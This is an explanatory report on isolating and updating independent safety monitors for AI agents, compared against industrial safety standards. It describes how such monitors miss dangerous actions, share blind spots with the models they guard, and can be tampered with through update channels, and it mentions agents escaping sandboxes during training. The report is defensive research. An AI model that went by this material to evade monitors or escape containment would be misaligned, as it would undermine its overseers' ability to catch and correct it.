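# Isolation and updating in independent AI safety monitors

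## What is an independent safety monitor, and why do isolation and updating conflict?

An independent safety monitor is a component that checks the behaviour of another system, called the guarded system, and is unlikely to fail for the same reason as that system. It can block or stop the guarded system, or raise an alarm. In a refinery, the guarded system might be the ordinary process controls, and the monitor a safety instrumented system, with separate sensors, logic and valves, that can shut the process down. In AI, the guarded system is a model, and increasingly an agent, which is a model that runs commands, edits files and sends network requests on someone's behalf. Engineers isolate these monitors so that neither the guarded system nor an intruder can corrupt them. But a monitor can be wrong from the start or become wrong later, and the barriers that keep intruders out also obstruct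 people trying to repair it.

Picture a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, running on a machine of its own. A programmer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, meaning stale side versions of a project. The agent finds branches on the shared server as well and issues a command to delete them. That command goes first to the classifier, which sorts it under "block". The command never runs, and the agent receives a refusal with the reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that does this job for the company's coding agent, and takes the branch example from a log of real incidents. (What Anthropic separates is the model. The machine of its own is a stricter version.)

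Such a monitor can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless action that it blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it lets through. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err on the side of blocking and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. The sample of 52 is small, but the increase is expected, since a monitor that blocks less will usually miss more. A monitor's operating point is its pair of false-positive and false-negative rates at the setting in use.

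Nearly every frontier AI system (the most capable models of the day) now has some form of monitoring, though the rigour varies greatly. Developers increasingly give the job to other models, partly because people do it badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. OpenAI runs a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox (a restricted area where it may work freely) and 720 went to the reviewing model, which refused seven.

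### Three paths into a monitor

This kind of monitor needs a path to observe the system it guards, a path to intervene, and a path for its owner to change the monitor.

Designers can make the first path quite narrow. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The company strips out the agent's own prose, because an agent could write persuasive excuses for a bad action, and the results of earlier actions, because they could contain hostile text from a web page. Without this information, if an agent proposes to cancel a particular job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it made up. Another approach bypasses the guarded machine's software. The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a monitor called DOCA Argus that runs on a separate processor and reads selected pieces of the host computer's memory directly.

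The path to intervene can also be narrow, with only two or three possible responses to an agent's action. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent and its supervisor into two virtual machines (software imitations of whole computers) that the chip itself keeps apart. The agent's machine has two working exits, one for network traffic and one for files, and the supervisor serves both. Even an agent that seizes complete control of its own operating system must send every file and network request through the supervisor, which allows or refuses it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) adds a third response. Its monitor can hold back a doubtful action while the agent continues with a provisional copy of its files, then release or discard the action once its consequences are visible.

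The update channel is hard to treat this way. Correcting a faulty threshold or model requires write access to it, and nobody knows in advance which part will be wrong, so the channel must be able to alter everything. It is also longer than it looks, because it includes the people who write a change, the machines that build it, the keys that sign it, whatever carries it, and the program that installs it.

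Airlock and KAIROS both mostly assume that this path is secure. In Airlock, the policy that sets which machines may communicate cannot be changed once installed, even by a compromised agent. Abdollahi and colleagues trust the user to choose the right rules for files and networks, and assume that those rules arrive by an authenticated route. Hempel and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker cannot reach the operator or the operator's policy. These assumptions are reasonable for research on containment, but they mean that the careful engineering goes into the first two paths rather than this one.

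### Kinds of isolation

Isolation covers several different limits on what can reach a monitor, and a monitor may have one without the others.

Physical isolation gives the monitor separate hardware, and perhaps a locked room. NVIDIA (2026) describes a product of this type, Sentry, which approves or denies agents' requests for access from a hardware layer apart from the computer where the agents run. Network isolation limits the monitor's connections. A firewall rule is the weak form, and a data diode, which is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, is stronger. An air gap means the monitor has no network connection to the outside. Software isolation keeps the monitor in a different process, container or virtual machine from the guarded system. It is cheap and common, but agents have broken it. Abdollahi and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from OpenAI of several agents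 that escaped their sandboxes during training. Airlock falls between physical and software isolation because its two virtual machines share a chip, but the chip's hardware and firmware keep them separate.

Organisational isolation concerns who has the authority to make changes. Anthropic's configuration guide lists three places where the classifier gets its rules: a file in the project, the user's settings, and administrator-managed settings. A rule has the same effect in all three, but different people can change it in each. Even a monitor behind an air gap has little organisational isolation if its administrator reports to the manager of a product it repeatedly blocks.

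### Why isolation is not independence

A monitor is independent to the degree that its failures are unrelated to those of the system it guards. Isolation protects the monitor from tampering, which is one way the two can fail together, but both can still be wrong for the same reason without any tampering.

Suppose a guarded model attempts something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, and its monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions in tests. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's typical mistakes, a dangerous action goes undetected in about one task in 10,000. Now suppose the developers trained the model and the monitor on the same data, and both learned the same blind spot. In the worst case, the monitor would miss every dangerous action the model attempts, or one per 1,000 tasks. The measured miss rate would still be 10%, because the testers chose other dangers. An air gap would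 not remove the shared blind spot. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single flaw or event that disables two protections at once.

How often models with similar training share errors is an empirical question that can't be answered by arithmetic alone. Anthropic's account of its classifier's misses offers suggestive evidence that they do share some. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes), the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's history. An overeager agent makes much the same mistake when it proposes the action, and here both the classifier and the agent were Claude models. This doesn't establish that common training was the cause, since the requests were ambiguous and a quite different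 monitor might have misjudged them too.

Isolation also leaves one route for influence open. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of AI agent security, argues that a monitor must sit outside the model it guards, but that this is not enough, because a model acting as monitor still reads text that the agent controls. Hempel and colleagues therefore limit the role of the model that rules on doubtful actions. They trust it to be benign but not to be correct, and let it decide only the cases that the written policy leaves open.

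A monitor can also have independent errors without being isolated. For example, a simple rule written by someone who had nothing to do with the guarded model may make errors very independent of the model's, yet run inside the agent's own process, where the agent can delete it.

### What may need changing

One response would be to make the monitor small, give it fixed rules and never update it. Hempel and colleagues tested something close to a small, fixed-rule monitor: a strict version of KAIROS that refused any action its written policy did not clearly allow. It stopped attacks about as well as the full version, but the agent finished only 42.7% of its legitimate tasks. With the full version, which uses a language model to decide doubtful cases, the agent finished 85.1%. That is a strong practical reason to use a learned monitor, whose judgement comes partly from a trained model. Such monitors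 also give their owners more to correct.

The parts that may need correcting run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A threshold, usually a single number: the score above which the monitor blocks.

2. A rule. Anthropic's classifier follows a fixed template with three slots that customers can edit, for what counts as trusted, what to block and what to exempt. The defaults include more than twenty rules for blocking.

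3. Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Installing new ones is only a matter of replacing files, but nobody can read off from them what the monitor will now miss, so the owner has to test it again. There will often be a reason to do so: Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

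4. Program code, including firmware, the low-level software built into a device that runs beneath the operating system. Airlock added more than 12,000 lines of code across firmware, operating systems and ordinary programs. Its two virtual machines also identify each other by a fingerprint computed from the software each one starts with. If the owner repairs the supervisor's operating system, the fingerprint changes, and the firmware will not connect the pair until the agent's machine has the new one on record. A repaired supervisor and an impostor fail this check in the same way.

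5. The keys that verify updates. A digital signature is a code that an author computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret made the signature and that the file has not changed since. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* includes signed security policies in its design for this purpose. The awkward case is replacing the key itself, since the monitor would normally rely on the old key to approve the new one, and the old one may be lost or stolen.

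6. Hardware. On the type of interrupt controller in current chips, the host computer can observe part of the signalling between Airlock's two machines. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a later generation of chips to close this gap, and a monitor already in service would need a new chip to benefit.

This ranking is by effort, not danger. Setting the threshold to an extreme value disables a monitor as effectively as replacing its code, and an intruder can do it in the same five seconds as the owner.

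### Two errors

Isolation and updating conflict because the access an owner needs to correct a monitor can also let an intruder change it. Open remote access makes tampering easier, while sealing the monitor completely makes correction impossible. Within a given design, most added precautions, such as a second signature, a waiting period or having a person carry a disk across an air gap, make malicious changes harder but urgent repairs slower. A better design may make the monitor both harder to tamper with and easier to correct, much as a better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives when adjusting the threshold would only trade one for the other.

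The second error is easy to underrate because a monitor that nobody changes looks safe. Anthropic had the evaluation group Apollo Research attack its classifier, then improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Without the update, the rate would have stayed at 12%, and at least two organisations would have known which attacks succeeded. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Monitors that are never updated also become less effective as the threats and the system they guard change.

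Whether a corrupted monitor is worse than an outdated one depends on the circumstances. A corrupted monitor can keep reporting that all is well, which makes it dangerous in a way that a merely outdated one is not. An owner who knows the monitor is wrong but cannot fix it must choose whether it fails closed, blocking everything, or fails open, letting everything pass. Failing closed is not always safe, because people work around obstacles. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

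A good deal of public research covers how to contain AI agents, and a growing amount covers how well monitors detect bad behaviour, but very little covers how to change an isolated monitor without opening it to attack. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from industrial plants, vehicles and ordinary software, where engineers have updated protective systems for decades and published some of their failures. This evidence applies well to update channels, because a signing key or a maintenance laptop works the same way whatever system it serves. It applies less well to learned monitors, because a plant engineer who changes a pressure limit knows what the new limit will do, while the owner of a retrained classifier has to find out how it behaves.

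## How much independence do safety standards require, and what does it buy?

Industrial safety standards allow a protective system to have some things in common with the equipment it guards, provided its designers identify what the two share and show that the shared part is small enough for the risk. The two standards that matter most here are IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, both from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is the general standard for any safety function that electrical or programmable equipment carries out. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries, chemical works and paper mills.

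The edition of IEC 61508 in force dates from 2010. A third edition is close. Voting on its part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, though the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists the text as in development. The requirements of IEC 61511 are in its part 1, whose second edition was published in 2016 and amended in 2017. IEC (2026) sells a pack labelled "IEC 61511:2026", but part 1 in that pack is still the 2016 text with the 2017 amendment.

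### Failure targets

Some chemical reactors overheat if too much reactant flows in. The ordinary controls, called the basic process control system, keep the temperature where production needs it. A safety instrumented system (SIS) also reads temperature sensors, and if the reading passes a limit, it shuts off the inflow and opens the vents. The SIS may not have to act for years. The important measure is the probability that it fails when needed, which the IEC standards divide into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs).

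| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The plant's owner works out which level each hazard needs. The scale deliberately stops at 0.00001. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition explains that this is about the best anyone can currently achieve with a relatively complex system, so nobody may claim a lower figure for a single system. Systems that face demands often, which IEC 61508 defines as more than once a year, have a separate scale in dangerous failures per hour.

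These numbers suit random failures, such as a valve that sticks or a relay that wears out, much better than systematic ones. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. The IEC concedes that nobody can in general put a probability on such failures. The standards instead prescribe which design techniques to use, what to document and who must check it. Builders who meet every requirement may claim the target figure, but this is a convention based on engineering judgement. That matters for learned monitors because their mistakes are nearly all systematic.

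### What separation is for

IEC 61511 treats separation between the control system and the SIS as the normal arrangement. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group, lists the standard's five reasons. Separation reduces failures common to both systems. It leaves engineers free to change, maintain and test the control system. It makes the SIS easier to validate and assess. It supports security, because revisions to the control system cannot affect the SIS. It also reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are properly designed.

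Only the first of these is about failures in the probabilistic sense. Most of the rest concern change. Engineers revise the control system far more often than the SIS, and if the two shared a controller, each revision would create doubt about whether the safety function still worked. Separating them avoids that doubt. The owner of an AI monitor gets the same benefit when the guarded model changes every few weeks, provided that the monitor does not need to change with it.

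The word "normally" means the standard allows some sharing if the owner can justify it. Clause 9.4 of IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the current text of IEC 61511-1, covers common-cause and dependent failures between layers of protection. The owner has to assess how likely one event is to disable several layers, and show that this likelihood is low enough compared with the risk reduction being claimed. The requirement is therefore stricter when more risk reduction is claimed, so a shared power supply might be tolerable beneath a SIL 1 function but unacceptable beneath a SIL 3 one.

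### The arithmetic of a shared failure

Suppose a plant has two protections, each of which fails with probability p when needed. If their failures are unrelated, both fail with probability p². With p = 0.01, that is 0.0001, or an average of once in every 10,000 times they are needed.

Now suppose that a share β of each protection's failures comes from causes that disable both at once, such as a flood, a wrong calibration procedure or a bug in a common library. The shared causes take out both protections with probability βp. The remaining failures are independent, and each protection has them with probability (1 − β)p, so they coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)². Adding the two gives approximately

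((1 − β)p)² + βp.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00009 and the second is 0.0005, for a total of 0.00059. The two protections therefore fail together about six times as often as they would if they were independent, even though 95% of each one's failures are unrelated to the other.

The second term also limits what redundancy can achieve. Adding the second protection cannot reduce the failure probability by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 when β is 0.05, however reliable the individual protections are. If engineers make each protection ten times better, so that p = 0.001, the calculation that assumes independence gives one joint failure in a million demands, but the formula gives about 51. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01 while leaving p at its original 0.01 lowers the total from 0.00059 to 0.0002.

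β is hard to estimate because joint failures are too rare at any one plant to count. Part 6 of IEC 61508 offers a scoring checklist for redundant hardware, which covers things like separate cable routes and separate maintenance staff and typically gives a value of a few per cent, but the result is a structured guess. The third edition will tighten this area, and IEC's 2025 draft of part 2 has a new mandatory annex on common-cause analysis. Requiring the analysis won't supply the missing data, though, and a β for sensors in a pipe can't be used to estimate one for two neural networks.

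### The dispute over integrated systems

How far apart the control system and the SIS should be is a live commercial argument, since suppliers sell both. The 61508 Association describes four arrangements:

- In an air-gapped arrangement the two have separate controllers, networks, workstations and engineering software, often from different suppliers.
- An interfaced arrangement adds a simple data link between the controllers, typically one whose messages cannot be routed onward to other networks.
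- In an integrated arrangement the controllers remain separate but sit on a common network, and engineers may program both from one workstation.
- In a common arrangement, control and safety functions run in the same controller.

The Association calls the air gap a "legacy concept" and reports that integrated systems are increasingly prevalent, but that there were still few common systems in 2017.

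One reason to separate the two systems is that when one supplier provides both, the same engineers are likely to design, modify and maintain them, and can make the same mistake twice. The 61508 Association therefore advises using separate teams, documents and test procedures for integrated systems, to restore some of the independence lost by sharing hardware. It also says that integration increases security risks. Clive de Salis, a process safety engineer who helps to write the IEC standards, argues in *CYBER and IEC61511* (2021) that several layers of defence are not enough if they resemble each other, because whatever technique defeats one will defeat the next. He wants some safeguards that cannot be attacked over a network, such as a pressure relief valve or a rupture disc, a plate that bursts at a set pressure. He also suspects that the motive for sharing hardware is to save money, since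 manufacturers can make one controller for both jobs and plants spend less on spare parts.

Advocates of integration argue first that separate safety systems are rarely as separate as their owners believe. Neil Peterson and Sergio Diaz, product managers at the automation supplier Emerson, make this argument in Chemical Processing's *Cybersecurity* (2022). Most plants want data from the SIS for test records, diagnostics and working out the order of events in an incident. Owners often think that a single link to the control system provides this data, but the SIS also has other connections, such as those to asset-management software and process databases. An integrated design can route all this traffic through one gatekeeper with its own protections. The 61508 Association, rather than the vendors, also makes a good engineering argument for integration. Owners who use two suppliers tend to assume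 that this already prevents shared failures, whereas the supplier of an integrated system has to identify shared failures explicitly and build in differences to counter them, and an outside certifier checks the result.

Peterson and Diaz's sharpest criticism is of how organisations meet the security assessment requirement in IEC 61511. The standard describes the assessment only at a high level, so many organisations find it easier to tick the boxes if they can call their system "air-gapped". But somebody still has to update the SIS, using a USB drive, a laptop or a permanent engineering workstation, each of which has been connected to something else. An assessor who accepts the label instead of inspecting the system never examines these devices.

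That criticism is right, but it doesn't show that integrated systems are safer. Peterson and Diaz, whose employer sells integrated systems, assert that an integrated SIS is at least as safe as an interfaced one, but offer no failure or intrusion data. They also exclude the fully separate design from their comparison because, they say, few such systems exist and a system without connections falls outside a traditional security assessment. This is close to the reasoning they object to. On the available evidence, a fair position is that separation reduces both shared failures and routes of attack, that we don't know by how much at any given plant, and that nobody should credit an owner with separation before tracing every connection, including those people carry in by hand.

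Nuclear regulators have been less willing to leave this to the owner's analysis. After a computer worm reached two non-safety systems at the Davis-Besse plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that its regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have only send-only communication with other systems (NRC, 2003). A send-only safety system can report its state but cannot receive anything. A data diode enforces this physically, typically with a laser at one end of a glass fibre and a light detector at the other, so that no signal can travel back. Unlike a value of β, the rule is easy to state and inspect. It also prevents repairs from being sent over the network, so each change has to arrive by another path, which the rule does not secure.

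### Who may change a safety system, and how

The second edition of IEC 61511 added clause 8.2.4, which addresses malicious change by requiring the owner to carry out a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system (SIS). The assessment must describe the devices it covers, the threats that could exploit their weaknesses, the consequences and likelihood of a security event, the measures already taken, and any further risk reduction needed. It must consider accidental events as well as attacks, in every phase from design to maintenance. Clause 11.2.12 requires the SIS design to be resilient enough for the risks found.

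The likelihood is the weak point of the assessment because attackers act deliberately and adapt to the defence, so there is no failure rate to look up. De Salis, who helped write the clause, accepts that any such assessment can only be qualitative for now. Control Global's *Secure the SIS* (2017) warns that a calculated probability may have no solid engineering basis. It recommends repeating the assessment whenever the owner changes the SIS or learns of a new weakness, and in any case about every three years.

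Several other clauses cover the update channel, though not under that name. Clause 11.7.3 requires access protection for the engineering interface, the connection staff use to change the program, bypass a function or alter its data. Staff may switch write access on or off only through a controlled process with documentation and authentication. Clause 11.8.6 restricts "forcing", in which a technician overrides a sensor reading or an output, and requires an alarm or announcement whenever this happens. A worked example in part 2 of the standard adds written approval for each person's access, and software that records who changed the logic, when, and how.

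The chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* finds these clauses insufficient. IEC 61508 requires no specific protective action, and only recommends a threat analysis if the analysts find malicious action reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access. The chapter gives the example of the plant's own security guards, who can watch each other when they patrol in pairs. If one sits down at a keyboard, the other cannot necessarily see what the first is doing, so working in pairs no longer reliably protects against a corrupt guard. The third edition of IEC 61508 will not fix these gaps, because its only binding requirements on malicious action concern the hazard analysis, and it refers readers to other standards.

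Ordinary, well-meant changes come under a different procedure, in clause 7.16 of IEC 61508-1 and clause 17 of IEC 61511-1. It grew out of accidents. Control Global traces the modern rules on managing change to the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England in 1974, which followed a badly managed modification. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Somebody writes a request that states the proposed change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect.
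2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis, which works out what the change could do to safety, including to functions that nobody means to alter.
3. If the change could affect safety, the work goes back to the earliest stage of the design process that it touches. A new trip limit may need only a recalculation, while a new hazard may need a new specification.
4. A person with the authority to do so approves the work before it begins.
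5. Engineers test the changed part again, along with whatever the impact analysis showed it could disturb, and update the records.

IEC's draft of part 2 adds that where particular versions have to work together, the procedure must ensure that they match.

An anecdote from de Salis about an unnamed British plant shows what the impact analysis is for. One weekend a controller in a safety system developed a fault. The maintenance engineer found another in the stores, from a different manufacturer but certified to the same level, and fitted it. A week later a government inspector asked how he had changed the proof-test interval, and he had no idea what the inspector meant. A proof test exercises the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, to reveal faults that could otherwise stay hidden until the system is needed. For a single device that develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ and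 is tested at intervals of T, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. If the new controller's λ were twice the old one's, keeping the old interval would double the failure probability without any visible sign at the plant. The certificate showed that the new controller could meet the level under its own conditions of use, but not that the two controllers were interchangeable.

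This procedure is slow, and it is based on the assumptions that changes to a safety system are rare and that a wrong change is worse than a late one. Both assumptions are reasonable for a pressure limit based on the strength of a steel vessel, because the steel does not adapt to the limit.

### When the monitor is a learned model

The failure bands give a rough idea of where today's AI monitors stand. Even SIL 1 requires a failure probability below 0.1 per demand. The 17% miss rate of Anthropic's classifier on real overstepping would put it outside that band, and its 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks would put it just inside. But the per-demand scale is meant for systems that are needed at most once a year. A busy fleet of agents will attempt something dangerous far more often, so the hourly scale applies, and there SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years of operation.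 If agents attempted 100 dangerous actions a year and the monitor missed 17% of them, it would fail 17 times a year. The standards address hazards that could kill someone, and not every overstepped instruction would do that. Still, the gap is large enough to show that a learned monitor of this sort can be useful as one layer of protection but cannot be the only safeguard against a serious physical hazard.

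The monitor's value as a layer depends on how its errors relate to those of the guarded model. In the earlier example, where a model attempts something dangerous in one task out of 1,000 and its monitor misses 10%, unrelated errors let 100 dangerous actions through per million tasks. If 5% of the model's dangerous actions come from a blind spot that the monitor shares, the number rises only to 145. If the developers then improve the monitor until it misses only 0.1% of dangerous actions outside the blind spot, 51 still get through, nearly all of them because of the blind spot. With unrelated errors, a 0.1% miss rate would let through only one.

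Two studies from 2025 suggest that shared errors among language models are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

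Goel, Strüber and colleagues studied how overlapping mistakes affect supervision in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. When one model graded others' answers, it gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it by this measure. In a separate experiment, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more when the two knew different things. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

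The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on exam questions when both are wrong. It is not a value of β, which concerns how often both fail. A monitor's task is also easier in some respects than that of the model it guards, because it only has to recognise that an action is dangerous. The findings apply most directly to a monitor that works out for itself what the agent should have done and objects if the answers differ, because it won't object when both reach the same wrong answer. For other monitors, the findings give reason to suspect shared failures, and the owner needs to test for them directly by comparing the monitor's miss rate on dangerous actions that the guarded model really proposed with its miss rate on dangers that testers invented. A much higher miss rate on the model's own actions would suggest a shared blind spot.

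Buying the monitor from another company probably helps, but less than it does in a refinery, and the benefit may shrink as models improve. A different kind of monitor, such as a hard rule, a check on the consequences of an action, or a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations), is more likely to be independent. Its independence still needs testing, since a probe, for example, depends on the model it monitors.

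### What the standards allow AI to do

The most detailed official treatment is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted word for word as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It gives guidance but imposes no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by how well existing safety methods can deal with the technology and how close the technology comes to the safety function.

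Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review fully under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear function whose parameters they can check. Class II AI needs additional methods, which are available. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III, though the code libraries beneath them may be Class I.

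The second line runs from level A1, where AI can make automated decisions within a safety system, to level D, where AI plays no part in the safety function and is segregated well enough that it cannot affect it. Level C, between them, includes AI that provides extra risk reduction but whose failure would not push the risk above the acceptable level. A learned monitor that alone decides whether a dangerous action proceeds belongs at A1. The same monitor would arguably belong at C if a sandbox and a set of hard limits would contain the damage without it. Its owner can therefore lower the demands on the monitor by strengthening the sandbox and limits, without changing the monitor itself.

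A footnote in TR 5469 allows the AI to learn only offline, during development, at every level except D. A monitor with any influence on safety may not adjust itself in service, because its behaviour would drift from what engineers had tested. All its corrections must therefore be deliberate changes from outside, which requires an update channel. The report accordingly advises designers to consider update procedures from the earliest stages.

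The modification procedure fits learned monitors badly. Engineers can test an ordinary safety measure separately from the others, but data added to a trained model to deal with one risk can change how it handles the rest. Engineers therefore cannot use an impact analysis to limit retesting to one part of the model, and have to retest everything. For example, Anthropic's classifier caught many new cases after an update but missed a few that it used to catch.

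TR 5469 allows a monitor to use AI if the monitor is independent enough of the primary system to justify it. To increase independence, the report suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, formulations of the problem, hardware, sensors and types of AI. However, one of its examples of a monitor is less independent, because it is a simpler network trained partly on the outputs of the model it is meant to check. Such a network is easy to build and may predict the model's confidence well, but it could easily inherit the model's blind spots, and only the independently labelled data also used in training would correct them. The report also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. This seems optimistic, because a simulation can reveal shared failures only in the situations that somebody thought to simulate.

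Hard limits can also make an AI system less useful. TR 5469 describes a non-AI supervisor that keeps an AI system within a safe range, and warns that simple limits can constrain the AI so much that it behaves like the limiter and brings no benefit. Hempel and colleagues measured a similar effect when their strict policy halved the number of tasks an agent could finish.

Binding rules are still being written. In IEC's draft of the third edition, IEC 61508 applies to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft makes no such provision for Class III software, although the hardware that runs it can have a SIL. Part 1 of the new specification will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to the planned scope in *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards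 body DIN. Part 3, which contains the worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

Security agencies have meanwhile taken a stricter position. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with Australian and other partners, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, and that people should remain responsible for those decisions.

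Engineers who want AI near a hazard today mostly take the same approach and choose level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) is typical. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a room, to help operators understand the leak. The emergency shutdown runs separately on a conventional safety controller and works whether or not the prediction is right. This design is sound where a gas sensor and a fixed threshold can recognise the danger. That option is rarely available for monitoring AI agents, because no sensor measures whether a user meant to delete a branch.

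## Why does a frozen AI monitor become wrong?

A learned monitor is stale when it has lost accuracy because its surroundings changed and it did not. This can happen when a new threat appears, meaning an attack or harm that the monitor's training did not cover, or when the owner retrains or replaces the guarded model. Handling a new threat requires new knowledge from outside the monitor, while a new version of the guarded model may require only a new measurement.

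### When the threats change

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail, a small classifier (1.7 billion parameters) that screens what people ask a language model and what the model answers. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed this guardrail through six rounds of updates, starting from the version released on 30 March 2026. Some of the new threats were familiar harms disguised in new ways. Others were plainly worded requests on topics missing from the training data, such as help with gambling.

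A stale monitor can miss many harmful requests of one kind while blocking many harmless requests of another. The March version caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests. On one new kind of disguise, it caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones written in the same style. Training on these threats raised detection to 99% and 98%, respectively, with fewer than 2% of harmless requests blocked in each case.

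Updating the guardrail for one threat did little to help it detect the next. On the last of the six threats, its F1 score (from 0 to 100, lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms) rose only from 58 to 69 over the first five updates. The sixth update, which covered that threat, raised it to 97.

A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Automated checks remove the faulty ones, and the system keeps every example that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some easy ones. It trains a new guardrail from the original base model on everything collected so far. The new version goes into service only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because each round starts from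 the base model, staff can discard a bad round by going back to the previous version.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. Timing starts when staff confirm the threat, so these figures exclude any time the threat went unnoticed. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception involved a language with little training data, and staff took over after two failed attempts.

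The study's improvement in detection is easier to trust than its comparison of hours. Sangfor supplied the traffic and the estimate of manual effort, two of the eight authors work there, and the lead author did the research as an intern at the company. The authors also chose which six of the fifteen threats to report in detail. But they published their test sets, and the final guardrail scored 92 to 97 on three attacks that they reproduced from other researchers' papers, up from 71 to 82 for the March version.

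The method also depends on access that an isolated monitor lacks. The system reads customers' live conversations and looks for clusters unlike anything in the training data, and customers report requests it missed. Models from three outside developers write the training examples, so they are also part of the update channel. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step because it makes the loop harder to poison.

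Even without an attacker, ordinary use can drift. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, partly because a small harmful passage can get lost when a probe averages over a long text. They redesigned the probe to respond to the strongest signal anywhere in the prompt, and their findings informed the probes Google deployed with its Gemini models. The new designs did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

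Retraining cannot help when the monitor never receives the information it needs. To stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic used one classifier to check questions and another to check answers. Testers found ways to obtain answers that looked harmless to the answer classifier, which had not seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers found about 19 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts with the pair and about 9 with the single classifier, though these rates rest on only 13 and 2 discoveries. The fix changed what information the monitor receives, which is harder to change in an isolated monitor than its weights.

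### When the guarded model changes

A monitor that reads text does not depend directly on the guarded model's internals, but a probe does. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. In one widely used model with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight of its own, and adds up the results:

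score = w · x + b

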